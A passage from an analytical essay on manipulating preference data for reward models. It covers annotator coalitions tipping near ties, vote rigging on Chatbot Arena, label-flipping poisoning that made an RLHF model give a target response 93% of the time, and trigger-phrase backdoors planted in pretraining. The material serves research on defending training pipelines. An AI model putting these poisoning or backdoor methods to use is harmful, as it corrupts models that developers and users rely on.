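A penalty on large weights restores some of the protection. If the developer adds 50 × w² to the total loss, where w is the weight on the political feature, an evenly split set of political labels leaves the direct answer 0.37 ahead. The coalition must flip about 220 labels to close that gap and another 22 to have an 84% chance of winning. That is eleven times as many flips as without the penalty, but still only 0.024% of the dataset. If the developer collects more political labels and keeps the penalty fixed, the 220 stays the same, while the 22 grows with the square root of the number of political labels and exceeds 220 beyond about 200,000. Stopping training early probably has a similar effect, since labels on a rare feature have little time to move its weight.

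In these examples, the size of the honest lead protects a question. Consensus labels are less informative than evenly split ones about the exact size of a gap. Each label adds p(1 − p) to the curvature that determines the effective number of labels. This is 0.09 on a 90–10 comparison and 0.25 on an even one, so a 90–10 label counts for 0.36 of an even one, and a 99–1 label counts for 0.04. The loss of information hardly matters against a lead of 800,000, but it matters a great deal when the contested gap is the difference between two large gaps, as in Xu and Kankanhalli's example, where nearly everyone preferred two responses to a third and a handful of flips could reverse the order of those two.

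### How much preference data is contested

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues reported disagreement rates of 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2. They also reported Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

Published figures for cleaned datasets are much higher. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness ratings was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after the vendor tightened its quality checks and 0.791 after further processing. Along the way, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of all the annotations. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia report 0.89 for the dataset's successor, which they attribute to stricter recruitment and to filtering out outliers and high-disagreement comparisons. These kappas don't all measure quite the same thing, but a high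 value for a cleaned dataset is weak evidence of how often the original annotators agreed.

Even an unfiltered agreement rate doesn't show how many comparisons are near ties. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) covers 1,350 pairs of responses that show how AI agents handle private information, with 3,516 annotations. Two annotators of the same pair agreed on the better response 78.1% of the time. Treating each label as a plain choice between two responses, we would get that rate if opinion split about 87–13 on every pair, with no near ties, or if 44% of the pairs were exact ties and everyone agreed on the rest.

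Collecting more labels per pair would help distinguish these possibilities. With four annotators, 7% of pairs would split two–two in the uniform case and 16% in the mixed one. PrivacyAlign averages 2.6 annotations per pair. The most heavily annotated comparisons in Meta's dataset have at least ten annotators, but ten labels still leave a standard error of 16 percentage points on the honest share. Zhang and colleagues at Meta note that HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt, so analysis cannot recover the split on a particular prompt in either dataset.

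Many questions that people argue about may be too lopsided for the square-root threshold to apply, even though questions chosen to divide people should produce the most near ties. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from OpenAI in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries judged responses to prompts on value-laden subjects such as universal basic income. Participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good response, which the team used to score the responses. In a follow-up study on 140 of the prompts, an individual preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's combined ordering on about 75% of pairs. If the scores were equally reliable on close and lopsided pairs, these figures would imply an average majority of a little over 70%. The scores were probably more reliable on lopsided pairs, which would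 make the average majority smaller. Still, even a 60–40 split is far from a near tie when there are 10,000 labels, because the near-tie band then extends only half a percentage point either side of even.

Topic is a rough guide to where divisions lie. OpenAI compared people's rankings of responses with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. They agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. (People can disagree with a company's rules without disagreeing with each other, so this is only indirect evidence of near ties.)

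Many datasets barely cover the value questions on which people differ, because the responses being compared are so alike. To test how this affects training, the Meta team had GPT-4o label comparisons so that the response closer to a chosen value always won, then trained models on those comparisons. Models trained on ordinary responses, even ones sampled from 21 different models, beat the originals on that value only about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on deliberately varied responses won about 70 to 90% of the time.

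The labeller in this experiment resembles a coalition that controls every label, yet it achieved very little when the responses didn't differ in the relevant way. A lack of relevant comparisons therefore restricts a coalition of hired annotators, who must judge the responses they receive. But it also leaves few honest labels on the question, so a coalition that can create its own comparisons has few to outweigh. Users of a public chat product choose their own prompts, and so did the annotators in part of Meta's dataset.

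### How reward models score contested comparisons

If margins learned from consensus comparisons carry over to contested ones, reward models should often give contested comparisons large gaps, and they do. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry reward models to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. They measured the chance that a comparison on which annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions would have a smaller gap than one on which they agreed, so 0.5 means that gap size is uninformative. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so their gaps were, if anything, slightly larger where annotators were divided.

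Fitting the models to every annotator's label instead of majority labels didn't fix this, but it did make them less certain overall. On MultiPref comparisons where annotators agreed, the average probability the models assigned to the response they scored higher fell from 79% to 67%.

The models had no labels for the held-out test comparisons, so they had to rely on features those comparisons share with others. The experiment therefore supports the idea that agreement elsewhere in the data settles a question that has no labels of its own. It leaves open what would happen with a few thousand direct labels, which is the situation a coalition would face. Estimation error could also produce large gaps, and these models matched individual annotators' choices only 65 to 68% of the time. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by refitting on resampled labels, since a margin learned from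 consensus data would persist, while one caused by estimation error would change sign.

The result means that a developer who wants to audit the contested comparisons can't use the reward model's own gaps to find them. Models that predict a distribution of ratings did somewhat better, but the best of them reached only 0.65.

AI annotators can produce agreement on comparisons that divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref comparisons on which people disagreed, almost the same as the 73.1% for those on which they agreed. When people were divided between a response that complied with a request from a safety dataset and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. If a developer trained on such labels and dropped the ties, compliance would lead by more than half of the remaining labels. A small human coalition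 couldn't overturn that lead, but it would reflect the AI judge's preference on a question that divided people.

### Discarding near ties

Developers often remove contested comparisons before training because they consider them noisy or too subjective. For example, a developer might have 2,000 comparisons on an evenly split question, each labeled by five annotators and reduced to its majority label. The developer could keep all of them, only those on which at least four annotators agree, or only the unanimous ones. The last two columns show how many panel places a coalition must fill to shift the margin by one standard deviation, which gives it an 84% chance of winning.

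| Comparisons kept | Number left | Chance variation in the margin | Places needed, one member per panel | Places needed, members packed onto a few panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 45 | 119 | 134 |
| At least four of five agree | 750 | 27 | 110 | 110 |
| Unanimous | 125 | 11 | 179 | 56 |

The four-of-five filter removes 62% of the comparisons on this question but only about 8% of those on a 90–10 question, so the dataset looks much more settled afterwards. The coalition's task hardly changes, because although one member on a panel now shifts the expected margin by 0.25 instead of 0.375, the noise from honest annotators has shrunk by slightly more.

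A unanimity rule hinders a coalition whose members are spread across panels, because a single honest dissenter is enough to discard a comparison, but it makes the attack much easier for a coalition that can fill whole panels. Eleven captured panels of five are enough, because only 125 honest comparisons remain to outweigh them. Assigning annotators at random therefore matters more when a developer filters strictly.

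Some filters also let a coalition delete other people's labels. Wang and colleagues removed a comparison if even one annotator marked neither response as valid. Suppose honest annotators lean 70–30 against the coalition on a five-person panel. One member's vote for the coalition's response improves the coalition's expected margin by about 0.37 of a comparison, while getting the comparison deleted improves it by 0.67, since the coalition would probably have lost. So a coalition could vote on the close comparisons and delete the ones it expects to lose. With only three annotators, an extreme score can have the same effect, because the team also dropped comparisons whose three closest scores were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. A vendor would probably notice someone who rejected very many comparisons, but the contested question has only 2,000 comparisons.

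A developer can also avoid contested labels by never asking for them. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop abstract, describes asking annotators only easy questions as one current remedy for unreliable feedback. The reward model then has to score the contested question using whatever features that question shares with the easy ones. If labels on the contested question still arrive, for example from a public feedback button, there are almost no honest labels to offset them.

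CoVal can give a lot of weight to a criterion that few people support. The full version weights each criterion in proportion to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote in a criterion, only that participant rated it, because the others never saw it. A written-in criterion that its writer gave the maximum rating of 10 therefore counts about as much as one that 17 people rated 5 on average. A shorter core version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

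### Discarding annotators

Developers can also remove people instead of comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 18.6% of harm verdicts flip after such filtering, but this figure concerns ratings of single prompts rather than comparisons of responses. The ratings come from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers favored borderline cases, aiming to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

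Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed on 11. The headline figure of 18.7% (28 prompts) appears to add the two. Only the 11.3% measures the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, and that effect would probably be smaller on prompts not selected for being borderline.

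The direction of the change matters more for coalitions than its size. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the less consistent half changes which opinions the data represents. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured inconsistency. They compared the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread across random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every prompt on a theme as very harmful looks consistent, while someone who separates the mild prompts from the severe ones can look inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the measure, and there was no distinct group of bad annotators to remove.

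Filtering labels for consistency is unlikely to hurt a coalition, because its members have agreed on their answer in advance. Suppose the filter removes half of the 2,000 honest labels on the evenly split political question and none of the coalition's 45. The standard deviation of the honest margin falls from 45 to 32, and the coalition's chance of winning rises from 84% to 92%. If the remaining honest annotators lean 53–47 toward one answer, that answer also has an expected lead of 60 labels, nearly two standard deviations. That lead could defeat the coalition if it favors the other answer, or make it unnecessary if it favors the same one.

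Comparing annotators with their peers works better, but mainly where people agree. An honest annotator who labels twenty 90–10 comparisons will disagree with the majority on about two of them. A coalition member who opposes the majority on all twenty should be easy to spot. On an evenly split question, though, every honest annotator disagrees with about half of the others, and so does a coalition member. If coalition members label honestly everywhere else, their agreement rates look normal. To find them, the developer would have to check whether the same people keep taking the same side of the same question, but honest people with firm views do that too.

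## What poisoning and leaderboard experiments show

Nearly all the thresholds so far come from theorems and worked examples, but two kinds of experiment come close to testing them. In one, researchers tamper with the votes behind AI leaderboards, which use the Bradley-Terry model to rank whole language models. In the other, they corrupt training data to see how reward models and language models change. Leaderboards are the simpler case because each model has its own free score, as in the Borda theorem, and nothing generalises from one prompt to another.

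### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they could delete from a leaderboard to change the model at the top. Because there are far too many sets of votes to test them all, they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed. This took two deletions on Chatbot Arena and 92 on MT-bench, where judges, mostly graduate students, compared six models on 80 carefully written questions.

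| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes (N) | Deletions that changed the top model | √N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 240 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 223 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 173 |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 156 |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 102 |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 58 |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 49 |

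The method can overlook a smaller set, so the true minimum may be lower than these figures.

The number of deletions has no consistent relation to √N. It is under 1% of √N for the human votes on Chatbot Arena and about 160% for those on MT-bench. The largest dataset needed the fewest deletions. Within a single dataset of 57,477 votes, it took 29 deletions to change which models were in the top three, 3 to change the top five, and 1 to change the top ten.

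The gap between the two models' scores matters much more. Huang and colleagues found that pairs with similar scores generally changed places after fewer deletions. They also removed every Chatbot Arena match involving the second-placed model, which left the leader with a more distant rival. The number of deletions needed to displace the leader then rose from 2 to 38. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it rose to 63.

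### Why two votes is not a coalition size

Huang and colleagues chose which votes to delete after seeing all of them. A coalition has to decide how to vote before it knows how honest voters will vote, and it controls only its own votes.

In the coin-toss model, with 10,000 honest labels on an evenly split comparison, the winner's margin is below ten about 8% of the time. Deleting ten labels afterwards is then enough to reverse the result. But a coalition of ten that commits in advance raises its chance of winning only from 50% to 54%. So if a handful of votes turns out to be decisive, that shows the contest was close, not that a handful of people could usually swing one like it.

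The contest for first place on Chatbot Arena was extremely close. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the human votes at random, about 575 of them, the top model changed in 23 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it changed in 3. Deleting a small fraction f of the votes at random typically moves the fitted gap between two models by √f times its standard error. If only the runner-up could replace the leader, these rates imply a lead of 0.06 to 0.07 standard errors. On every other leaderboard, deleting 1% at random never changed the top model.

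To have an 84% chance of deciding such a contest in advance, a coalition would need to move the gap by a full standard error. If two deletions were only just enough to erase the lead, moving the gap that far would take the equivalent of about 30 equally influential deletions. That is still far below 240, the approximate square root of the dataset's 57,477 votes, because most of those votes compare other models and add little to the effective number of votes on the gap between these two.

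### How upsets settled a near tie

In both decisive votes, one of the top two models, a version of GPT-4, lost to a much weaker open model. One user had asked how to package Python classes, and the other wanted C++ project ideas for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed the responses to GPT-5.1, and both times it chose the one the user had rejected.

These votes had so much influence because the fit sets each model's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number, which is the matching condition from the Borda proof. If a model lost a match it had a 95% predicted chance of winning, deleting that match leaves its actual wins unchanged but lowers its predicted wins by 0.95, so its score has to rise until the two are equal again. Deleting a loss in an even match lowers predicted wins by only 0.5.

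The two leaders whose order changed were nearly tied, as the second position predicts. But the two votes that changed their order came from match-ups on which nearly everyone would have agreed, which complicates that position. An audit of the direct matches between the leaders would have missed both votes.

### Adding votes to a leaderboard

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated something closer to a coalition in an election, which can add votes but cannot remove other people's. They took about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, treated 90% of those votes as the existing record, and added coordinated votes to promote a target model. They ran the simulation offline, so the added votes never reached the real leaderboard.

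A coalition on Chatbot Arena can't choose which models it is shown. If the site draws pairs uniformly from 129 models, the target appears in only about 1.6% of matches. In simulations where the target started in 92nd place, one coalition voted only in those matches, while another could vote in every match. A result between two other models can also change the target's rank, because the Bradley-Terry fit links all the scores.

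| Matches the coalition saw | Places gained by voting only on the target | Places gained by using every match |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking. In the table, the coalition that used every match needed about 1,000 matches per place gained at first and about 2,000 later. Min and colleagues contrast their method with another study's estimate that a coalition voting only on its target needs more than 10,000 matches per place. In their own simulation, such a coalition needed about 4,000 to 5,000.

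Counting votes instead of matches reverses the comparison. In 20,000 matches, the target would appear about 310 times, so the coalition that voted only on the target gained its five places with roughly 310 votes, or about 60 per place. The other coalition cast up to 20,000 votes to gain ten places. A vote on the target therefore raised its rank far more, but a coalition that cast only those votes left more than 98% of its matches unused.

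Indirect votes can still raise a model's rank substantially. When the simulation never showed the target, 20,000 votes on other models raised it by five or six places. In the same way, the coalition in the earlier three-response example put A ahead of B by changing labels that compared them with C.

Min and colleagues also tried ignoring any vote for a model whose predicted chance of winning was below 30%. The coalition that used every match still gained six or seven places instead of ten. A filter like this would tend to remove decisive upsets of the kind that Huang and colleagues found, but it would also remove honest votes from people who preferred the weaker model's answer.

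The number of votes needed to gain a place depends on how close the models' scores are in that part of the ranking, so the figure of 1,000 doesn't establish a square-root threshold, even though it is near the square root of the number of existing votes (about 1,240). The simulation also hardly varied the amount of honest data. Its largest change, adding 100,000 votes from other users, reduced the coalition's gain by about one place on average. Those votes increased the data by only 6.5%, which would raise a square-root threshold by about 3% and a proportional one by 6.5%, a difference too small for the simulation to detect.

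### Flipping labels in reward models

A much-quoted figure from an early study of reward models seems to undercut the second position. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to raise or lower one chosen response's score relative to others. Their language-model test used about 30,000 comparisons of responses by harmfulness and a reward model built from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave nearly complete success in both directions.

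The promoted response was the one the uncorrupted reward model scored lowest, so this was far from a tie. If overturning a firm consensus takes a fixed share of the data, 90 flips out of 30,000 seem far too few. That is fewer even than √30,000, or about 173.

Wu and colleagues trace the result to repetition in the dataset, which has relatively few distinct prompts and responses. The same response, or one very like it, therefore appears in many comparisons. Flipping the labels on those comparisons changes much of the evidence about the target, since most of the other labels concern different responses. If 120 labels bear on the target, 90 flips would change three-quarters of them, enough to overturn a consensus. On this reading, the experiment shows how small the effective number of labels can be for a single response, which doesn't contradict the second position.

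The result also comes from a single run, because training the model was expensive. A coalition threshold is about probabilities, and one run can't show how often 90 flips would succeed if different honest annotators had supplied the other labels.

The flipped labels also changed the language model's behaviour. In a further test with a randomly chosen target, the model gave the target response less than 1% of the time before the attack. After Wu and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels and trained the model with RLHF, it gave that response 93% of the time. Flipping 5% raised the rate to 99%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons barely fell, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would probably not have noticed the attack.

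Results on other tasks varied widely. These are the best success rates for promoting a low-scoring target:

| Task | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of chatbot responses | 0.3% | Nearly 100% |
| Amazon product ratings, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon product ratings, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Amazon product ratings, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 10% | About 90% |
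| Simulated robots (Reacher and Walker) | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | Up to nearly 50% |

The product-rating tests suggest that the type of reward model matters too. The attack needed twice as many flips to reach complete success against the linear model as against the neural network. This fits the earlier suggestion that a single target is easier to move in a more flexible model, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the tests don't show that flexibility is the cause.

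Wu and colleagues also point out that a small number of people can label a large dataset. The larger collection from which their harmfulness data came had about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs but only 70 annotators. If everyone contributed equally, one annotator would control 1.4% of the data, almost five times the share that was enough in the experiment, and four would control nearly 6%. However, an annotator would need to receive the right comparisons, whereas Wu and colleagues could flip any label.

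### Added labels and flipped labels

Later studies have tried to prove how many corrupted labels it takes to produce a chosen result. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing dataset to bring the trained model within a fixed distance of a target policy (a complete specification of how likely the model is to give each response). They derived upper and lower bounds on the number of added comparisons this requires for both RLHF and DPO. Their results suggest that DPO tends to stay closer to the model's starting behaviour than RLHF does when the target is far from it.

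Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, summarise the earlier result as requiring a number of added comparisons that grows linearly with the original dataset. They then studied flips, using a simplified form of DPO in which the model's preferences depend linearly on fixed features. In this setting, flipping a label always changes the gradient of the training loss by the same vector, whatever the model's current parameters. For a target policy to become the best fit, the flips have to cancel the gradient that the honest labels produce there. This gives a lower bound:

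number of flips ≥ size of the honest gradient at the target / largest change one flip can make

The bound is compatible with both linear and square-root growth in the number of flips needed. The honest gradient is a sum over n labels. If the target stays a fixed distance from what the honest labels support, the gradient grows in proportion to n, and so does the minimum number of flips. A coalition that only wants to tip a near tie has to move the parameters by about 1/√n, so the gradient it must cancel is about n × 1/√n = √n. The linear requirement for reaching a fixed target is therefore no evidence against a square-root threshold for reversing a close order.

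The experiments by Yang and colleagues don't test either rate. The researchers used subsets of 50 or 401 comparisons from a public preference dataset. They constructed each target by flipping 7 or 10 labels, so a small successful set was guaranteed to exist, and then checked whether their algorithms could find those flips. In a test with 50 comparisons, the recovered flips moved the trained policy well away from the uncorrupted one.

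On a single comparison, flipping a label moves the margin only twice as far as adding one, so this difference can't turn linear growth into square-root growth. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) contrasts a proof that an attacker may have to add a large set of comparisons with newer attacks that flip a small, carefully selected subset. Such results can make added labels look much less dangerous than flipped ones, but the attackers in these studies had different targets and datasets of very different sizes. On HH-RLHF's 160,800 comparisons, even the reduced attack by Kusaka and colleagues flipped thousands of labels.

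### When a constant number is enough

One set of experiments did vary the amount of clean data widely, and the threshold hardly grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Under a square-root rule, 20 times as much clean data would have required about 4.5 times as many planted documents.

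Larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide some of the dilution by harmless data. But when the team fine-tuned a single eight-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

This result probably doesn't carry over to contested comparisons, where it would mean that a coalition of fixed size could keep its influence however many honest labels a developer collected. The trigger was a phrase that ordinary training data would almost never contain, so practically no clean examples taught the model to respond to it differently. The fine-tuning data included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, but none of those requests contained the trigger, so the model could learn to treat requests with and without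 it differently. On a contested comparison, honest annotators label the same question that the coalition wants to influence, and the square root comes from the chance variation in their labels.

More clean text doesn't protect a model against a trigger that the text never mentions, just as a million arithmetic comparisons didn't protect the political question in the earlier example. Souly and colleagues' findings therefore support the claim that agreement elsewhere in the data may offer little protection, though they didn't measure the threshold on a question where honest people disagree.

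The attackers also wrote whole documents or responses for the model to imitate, while most annotators choose between two responses supplied by someone else. The researchers measured behaviour after a trigger that would rarely appear in ordinary use, whereas a coalition on a contested question wants to change how the model responds to everyone who asks about it.

### The experiment that is missing

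A direct test would vary the amount of honest data, the honest margin and the size of the coalition together, but no such study has turned up. Huang and colleagues changed the margin by removing rival models, but they picked votes with hindsight. Min and colleagues varied the coalition's size against an almost fixed record. Wu and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels within each dataset. Souly and colleagues varied both clean and poisoned data, but their attack had no honest majority or near tie to overcome. They note that the earlier poisoning studies they reviewed, including work on preference learning, had not examined how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data.

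Such a test wouldn't need many human annotators. Researchers could use a large reward model to generate honest labels, as Aouad and colleagues did for up to 300,000 comparisons, and add noise to set the margin on a chosen question. The coin-toss calculation makes clear predictions for how many flips a coalition would need for an 84% chance of reversing the order:

| Honest labels bearing on the question | Flips needed at an even split | Flips needed when 55% oppose the coalition |
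|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 550 |
| 100,000 | 158 | 5,157 |

Each combination would need many fresh draws of honest labels. Estimating a success rate of 84% with a standard error of about four percentage points takes roughly 80 runs. Using small reward models would make that many runs practical.

The most informative version of the experiment would spread the labels over many different prompts and require the reward model to generalise between them. If the number of label flips needed to change the outcome at an even split still rose tenfold when the data grew a hundredfold, the square-root threshold would apply to reward models as well as elections. If it rose more slowly, collecting more data would protect contested questions even less than the election theorems suggest.

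## Whether a different fitting rule can raise the threshold

The worked examples so far mostly use the standard logistic fit, but researchers have proposed other rules for fitting the same labels that should resist manipulation better. How much these can help depends on where the square-root threshold comes from. It comes partly from the data, because honest labels on an evenly split comparison leave a margin that varies by about √n whatever the developer does with them, and partly from the rule that turns this small margin into a decision.

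### What fixed, symmetric rules have in common

If 10,000 annotators are evenly split between A and B, the number of labels for A falls between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. Under a rule that uses no randomness and treats annotators alike, that number alone determines the winner. If the rule also gives each response at least a 10% chance of winning, A must win at some number in that range and B at another, because otherwise one of them would win less than 10% of the time.

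Suppose 400 of the annotators form a coalition. The other 9,600 will nearly always supply between 4,700 and 4,900 labels for A, so the coalition can bring the total to any number from 4,900 to 5,100 and choose the winner. If extra labels for A never hurt A, the members don't need to know how the others voted. With a million annotators, the same argument requires a coalition of 4,000. The theorem by Mossel and colleagues on large coalitions covers more than two responses.

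A better-designed deterministic rule can therefore change the multiple of √n and what happens far from a tie, but it can't make the threshold on a near tie grow faster than √n. A developer has to give up one of the conditions to get faster growth.

The easiest condition to give up is that both responses have a real chance of winning. Suppose B is the default, and A needs 55% of the labels to replace it. With 10,000 honest labels split evenly, a coalition would have to add about 1,220 labels, instead of the 100 needed under majority rule, for an 84% chance of installing A. But where 55% of honest annotators prefer A, about 110 added labels are now enough. The rule therefore protects questions near 50% but lets small coalitions decide questions near 55%, which were safe under majority rule.

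### Medians instead of averages

Suppose the developer fits a separate reward gap between A and B for each of 10,000 annotators. The honest gaps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and coalition members label so consistently that each has a gap of 5. If the developer averages the gaps, 20 added members have an 84% chance of putting their response ahead. With the median, the coalition needs 100 members for the same chance, because the median is positive exactly when more than half the gaps are positive, however large they are.

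The median also raises the threshold when honest opinion leans against the coalition. If the honest gaps average 0.2 against it, about 400 members can cancel that lead under averaging, but nearly 1,600 are needed under the median. On the tie, having 100 times as many annotators increases the coalition needed tenfold under either rule.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* builds a full training method on this idea, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

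1. Fit a separate list of feature weights to each annotator's labels.
2. Draw a region around each list that probably contains the annotator's true weights.
3. Take the median of each feature's weight across annotators, for every combination of lists the regions allow.
4. Give each candidate policy the lowest value it has under any of these medians, and choose the policy for which that value is highest.

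The method almost removes the incentive to misreport. An annotator who misreports can gain at most a constant times κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and n here is the number of labels per annotator. The factor κ is small when that annotator's comparisons cover every kind of behaviour the final model might show. Collecting a hundred times as many labels per annotator cuts the bound to a tenth.

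This guarantee covers one person at a time, so two annotators could still trade votes, each misreporting on a feature they care little about to help the other. It also doesn't limit the influence of sincere annotators, so a hundred newcomers who truly prefer A can still tip an even split among 10,000 annotators.

The method assumes that rewards are linear and that a policy can vary each feature independently, for example by making responses friendlier without making them longer. The paper proves that without some such assumption, any fully strategyproof method with k annotators achieves only 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case.

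The developer also needs to know who supplied each label, and needs many labels from each person. The bound on lost welfare has one term that shrinks like √(d/k) and another that grows like k√(d/n). To keep the second term constant while doubling the number of annotators, each annotator must supply four times as many labels. That might be feasible with 40 contractors, but not with millions of users who each click a few times. Fake accounts count as full annotators, so the median's only protection against them is to limit each to one vote.

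The median discards a minority's strong preferences. In the earlier example with eleven annotators, one person got a bad response chosen by pretending to care about a third feature. Under the median, that lie fails because ten of the eleven weights on the feature are zero. But ten of the eleven weights on the second feature are also zero, so the one person who really cares about it has no influence there. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves that the median has a similar drawback when one worker is more accurate than the rest. Even if everyone is truthful, the median never gives that worker full weight, so the median's average loss doesn't fall to zero over time.

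### Trimming surprising labels

A developer who doesn't know who supplied each label can try to remove bad labels instead. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker has inspected the data and altered at most a share ε of the comparisons. Its method fits the reward model, keeps the share 1 − ε of labels that are most likely under that model, refits on those, and repeats until the fit stops improving. This would tend to drop upsets like the two that decided first place on Chatbot Arena.

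If the comparisons cover all the features well, the error in the fitted weights is roughly proportional to ε, the corrupted share of the labels. Under weaker coverage assumptions, the bound on the policy's loss grows like √ε or the fourth root of ε, which is worse when ε is small. These bounds help against an attacker with a fixed share of the data when honest labels favor one option by a large margin, but not when the options are nearly tied. A coalition of √N labels among N has a share of 1/√N, so an error proportional to that share is about as large as the chance variation in honest labels, which is enough to reverse the order of nearly tied options.

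Trimming can even increase the effect of a narrow win. Suppose 10,000 honest labels split evenly and a coalition adds 100 for A. The ordinary fit gives a reward gap of 0.02. If the developer sets ε to 10%, the best trimmed fit discards 1,010 labels, all of them for B, and the gap rises to 0.25. With a tilt strength of 5 and a base model that writes both responses equally often, the trained model writes A 77% of the time instead of 52%.

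This trimming also removes honest minority labels on every divided question. On a 60–40 comparison with 10,000 labels, it removes a quarter of the minority's labels and none of the majority's. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, in simulations, trimmed logistic regression had a log-loss of 0.722 on clean held-out labels, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time.

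The developer also has to guess ε, and the guarantee no longer applies if fake accounts supply more than that share. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in preliminary grid-world simulations and left language models to future work.

### Answering in proportion to support

A developer who allows randomness can remove the threshold. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that settle each query separately. The developer uses each participant's estimated preferences to infer which of two responses that person would choose, then combines these votes. Only the direction of each vote counts, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The square-root threshold remains if the developer follows the majority on each query. Using the average vote as a probability instead is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which one participant drawn at random decides.

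A coalition's expected influence is then just its share of the participants. The table shows what 100 added votes for B do among 10,000 honest ones:

| Honest share preferring B | Chance that B wins by majority | Chance of B under a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% → 84% | 50% → 50.5% |
| 45% | Almost 0, before and after | 45% → 45.5% |
| 10% | Almost 0, before and after | 10% → 10.9% |

The random draw makes near ties safe, but it gives the coalition a little influence everywhere else, with the most where honest people oppose it most. If every honest share is equally likely, the coalition's average influence is about half a percentage point under either rule, but majority voting concentrates that influence on near ties.

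Whether that is an improvement depends on what the model is asked. If 1% of participants want the model to help with a dangerous request, a random draw would make it help 1% of the time. Few developers would accept that, though many might accept varied answers to questions about taste or politics.

Ordinary reward fitting already comes close to a random draw among labellers before the tilt sharpens it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled labels gives everyone the same average welfare as answering each query by sampling a labeller and copying that person's choice. The result requires linear rewards, a tilt strength of 1 and the same mix of queries in training and use. Lowering the tilt would therefore make the outcome change less abruptly near a tie, without a new fitting rule.

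Random dictatorship requires a list of participants, with weights that the developer fixes before seeing any answers. Fake accounts gain influence in proportion to their number, so 10,000 of them alongside 10,000 real participants would decide half the answers. Minorities keep their share of the answers, but feeling more strongly doesn't increase it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the rule can lose almost all the achievable welfare in the worst case, when a small group cares intensely and nearly everyone else mildly disagrees. They found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses.

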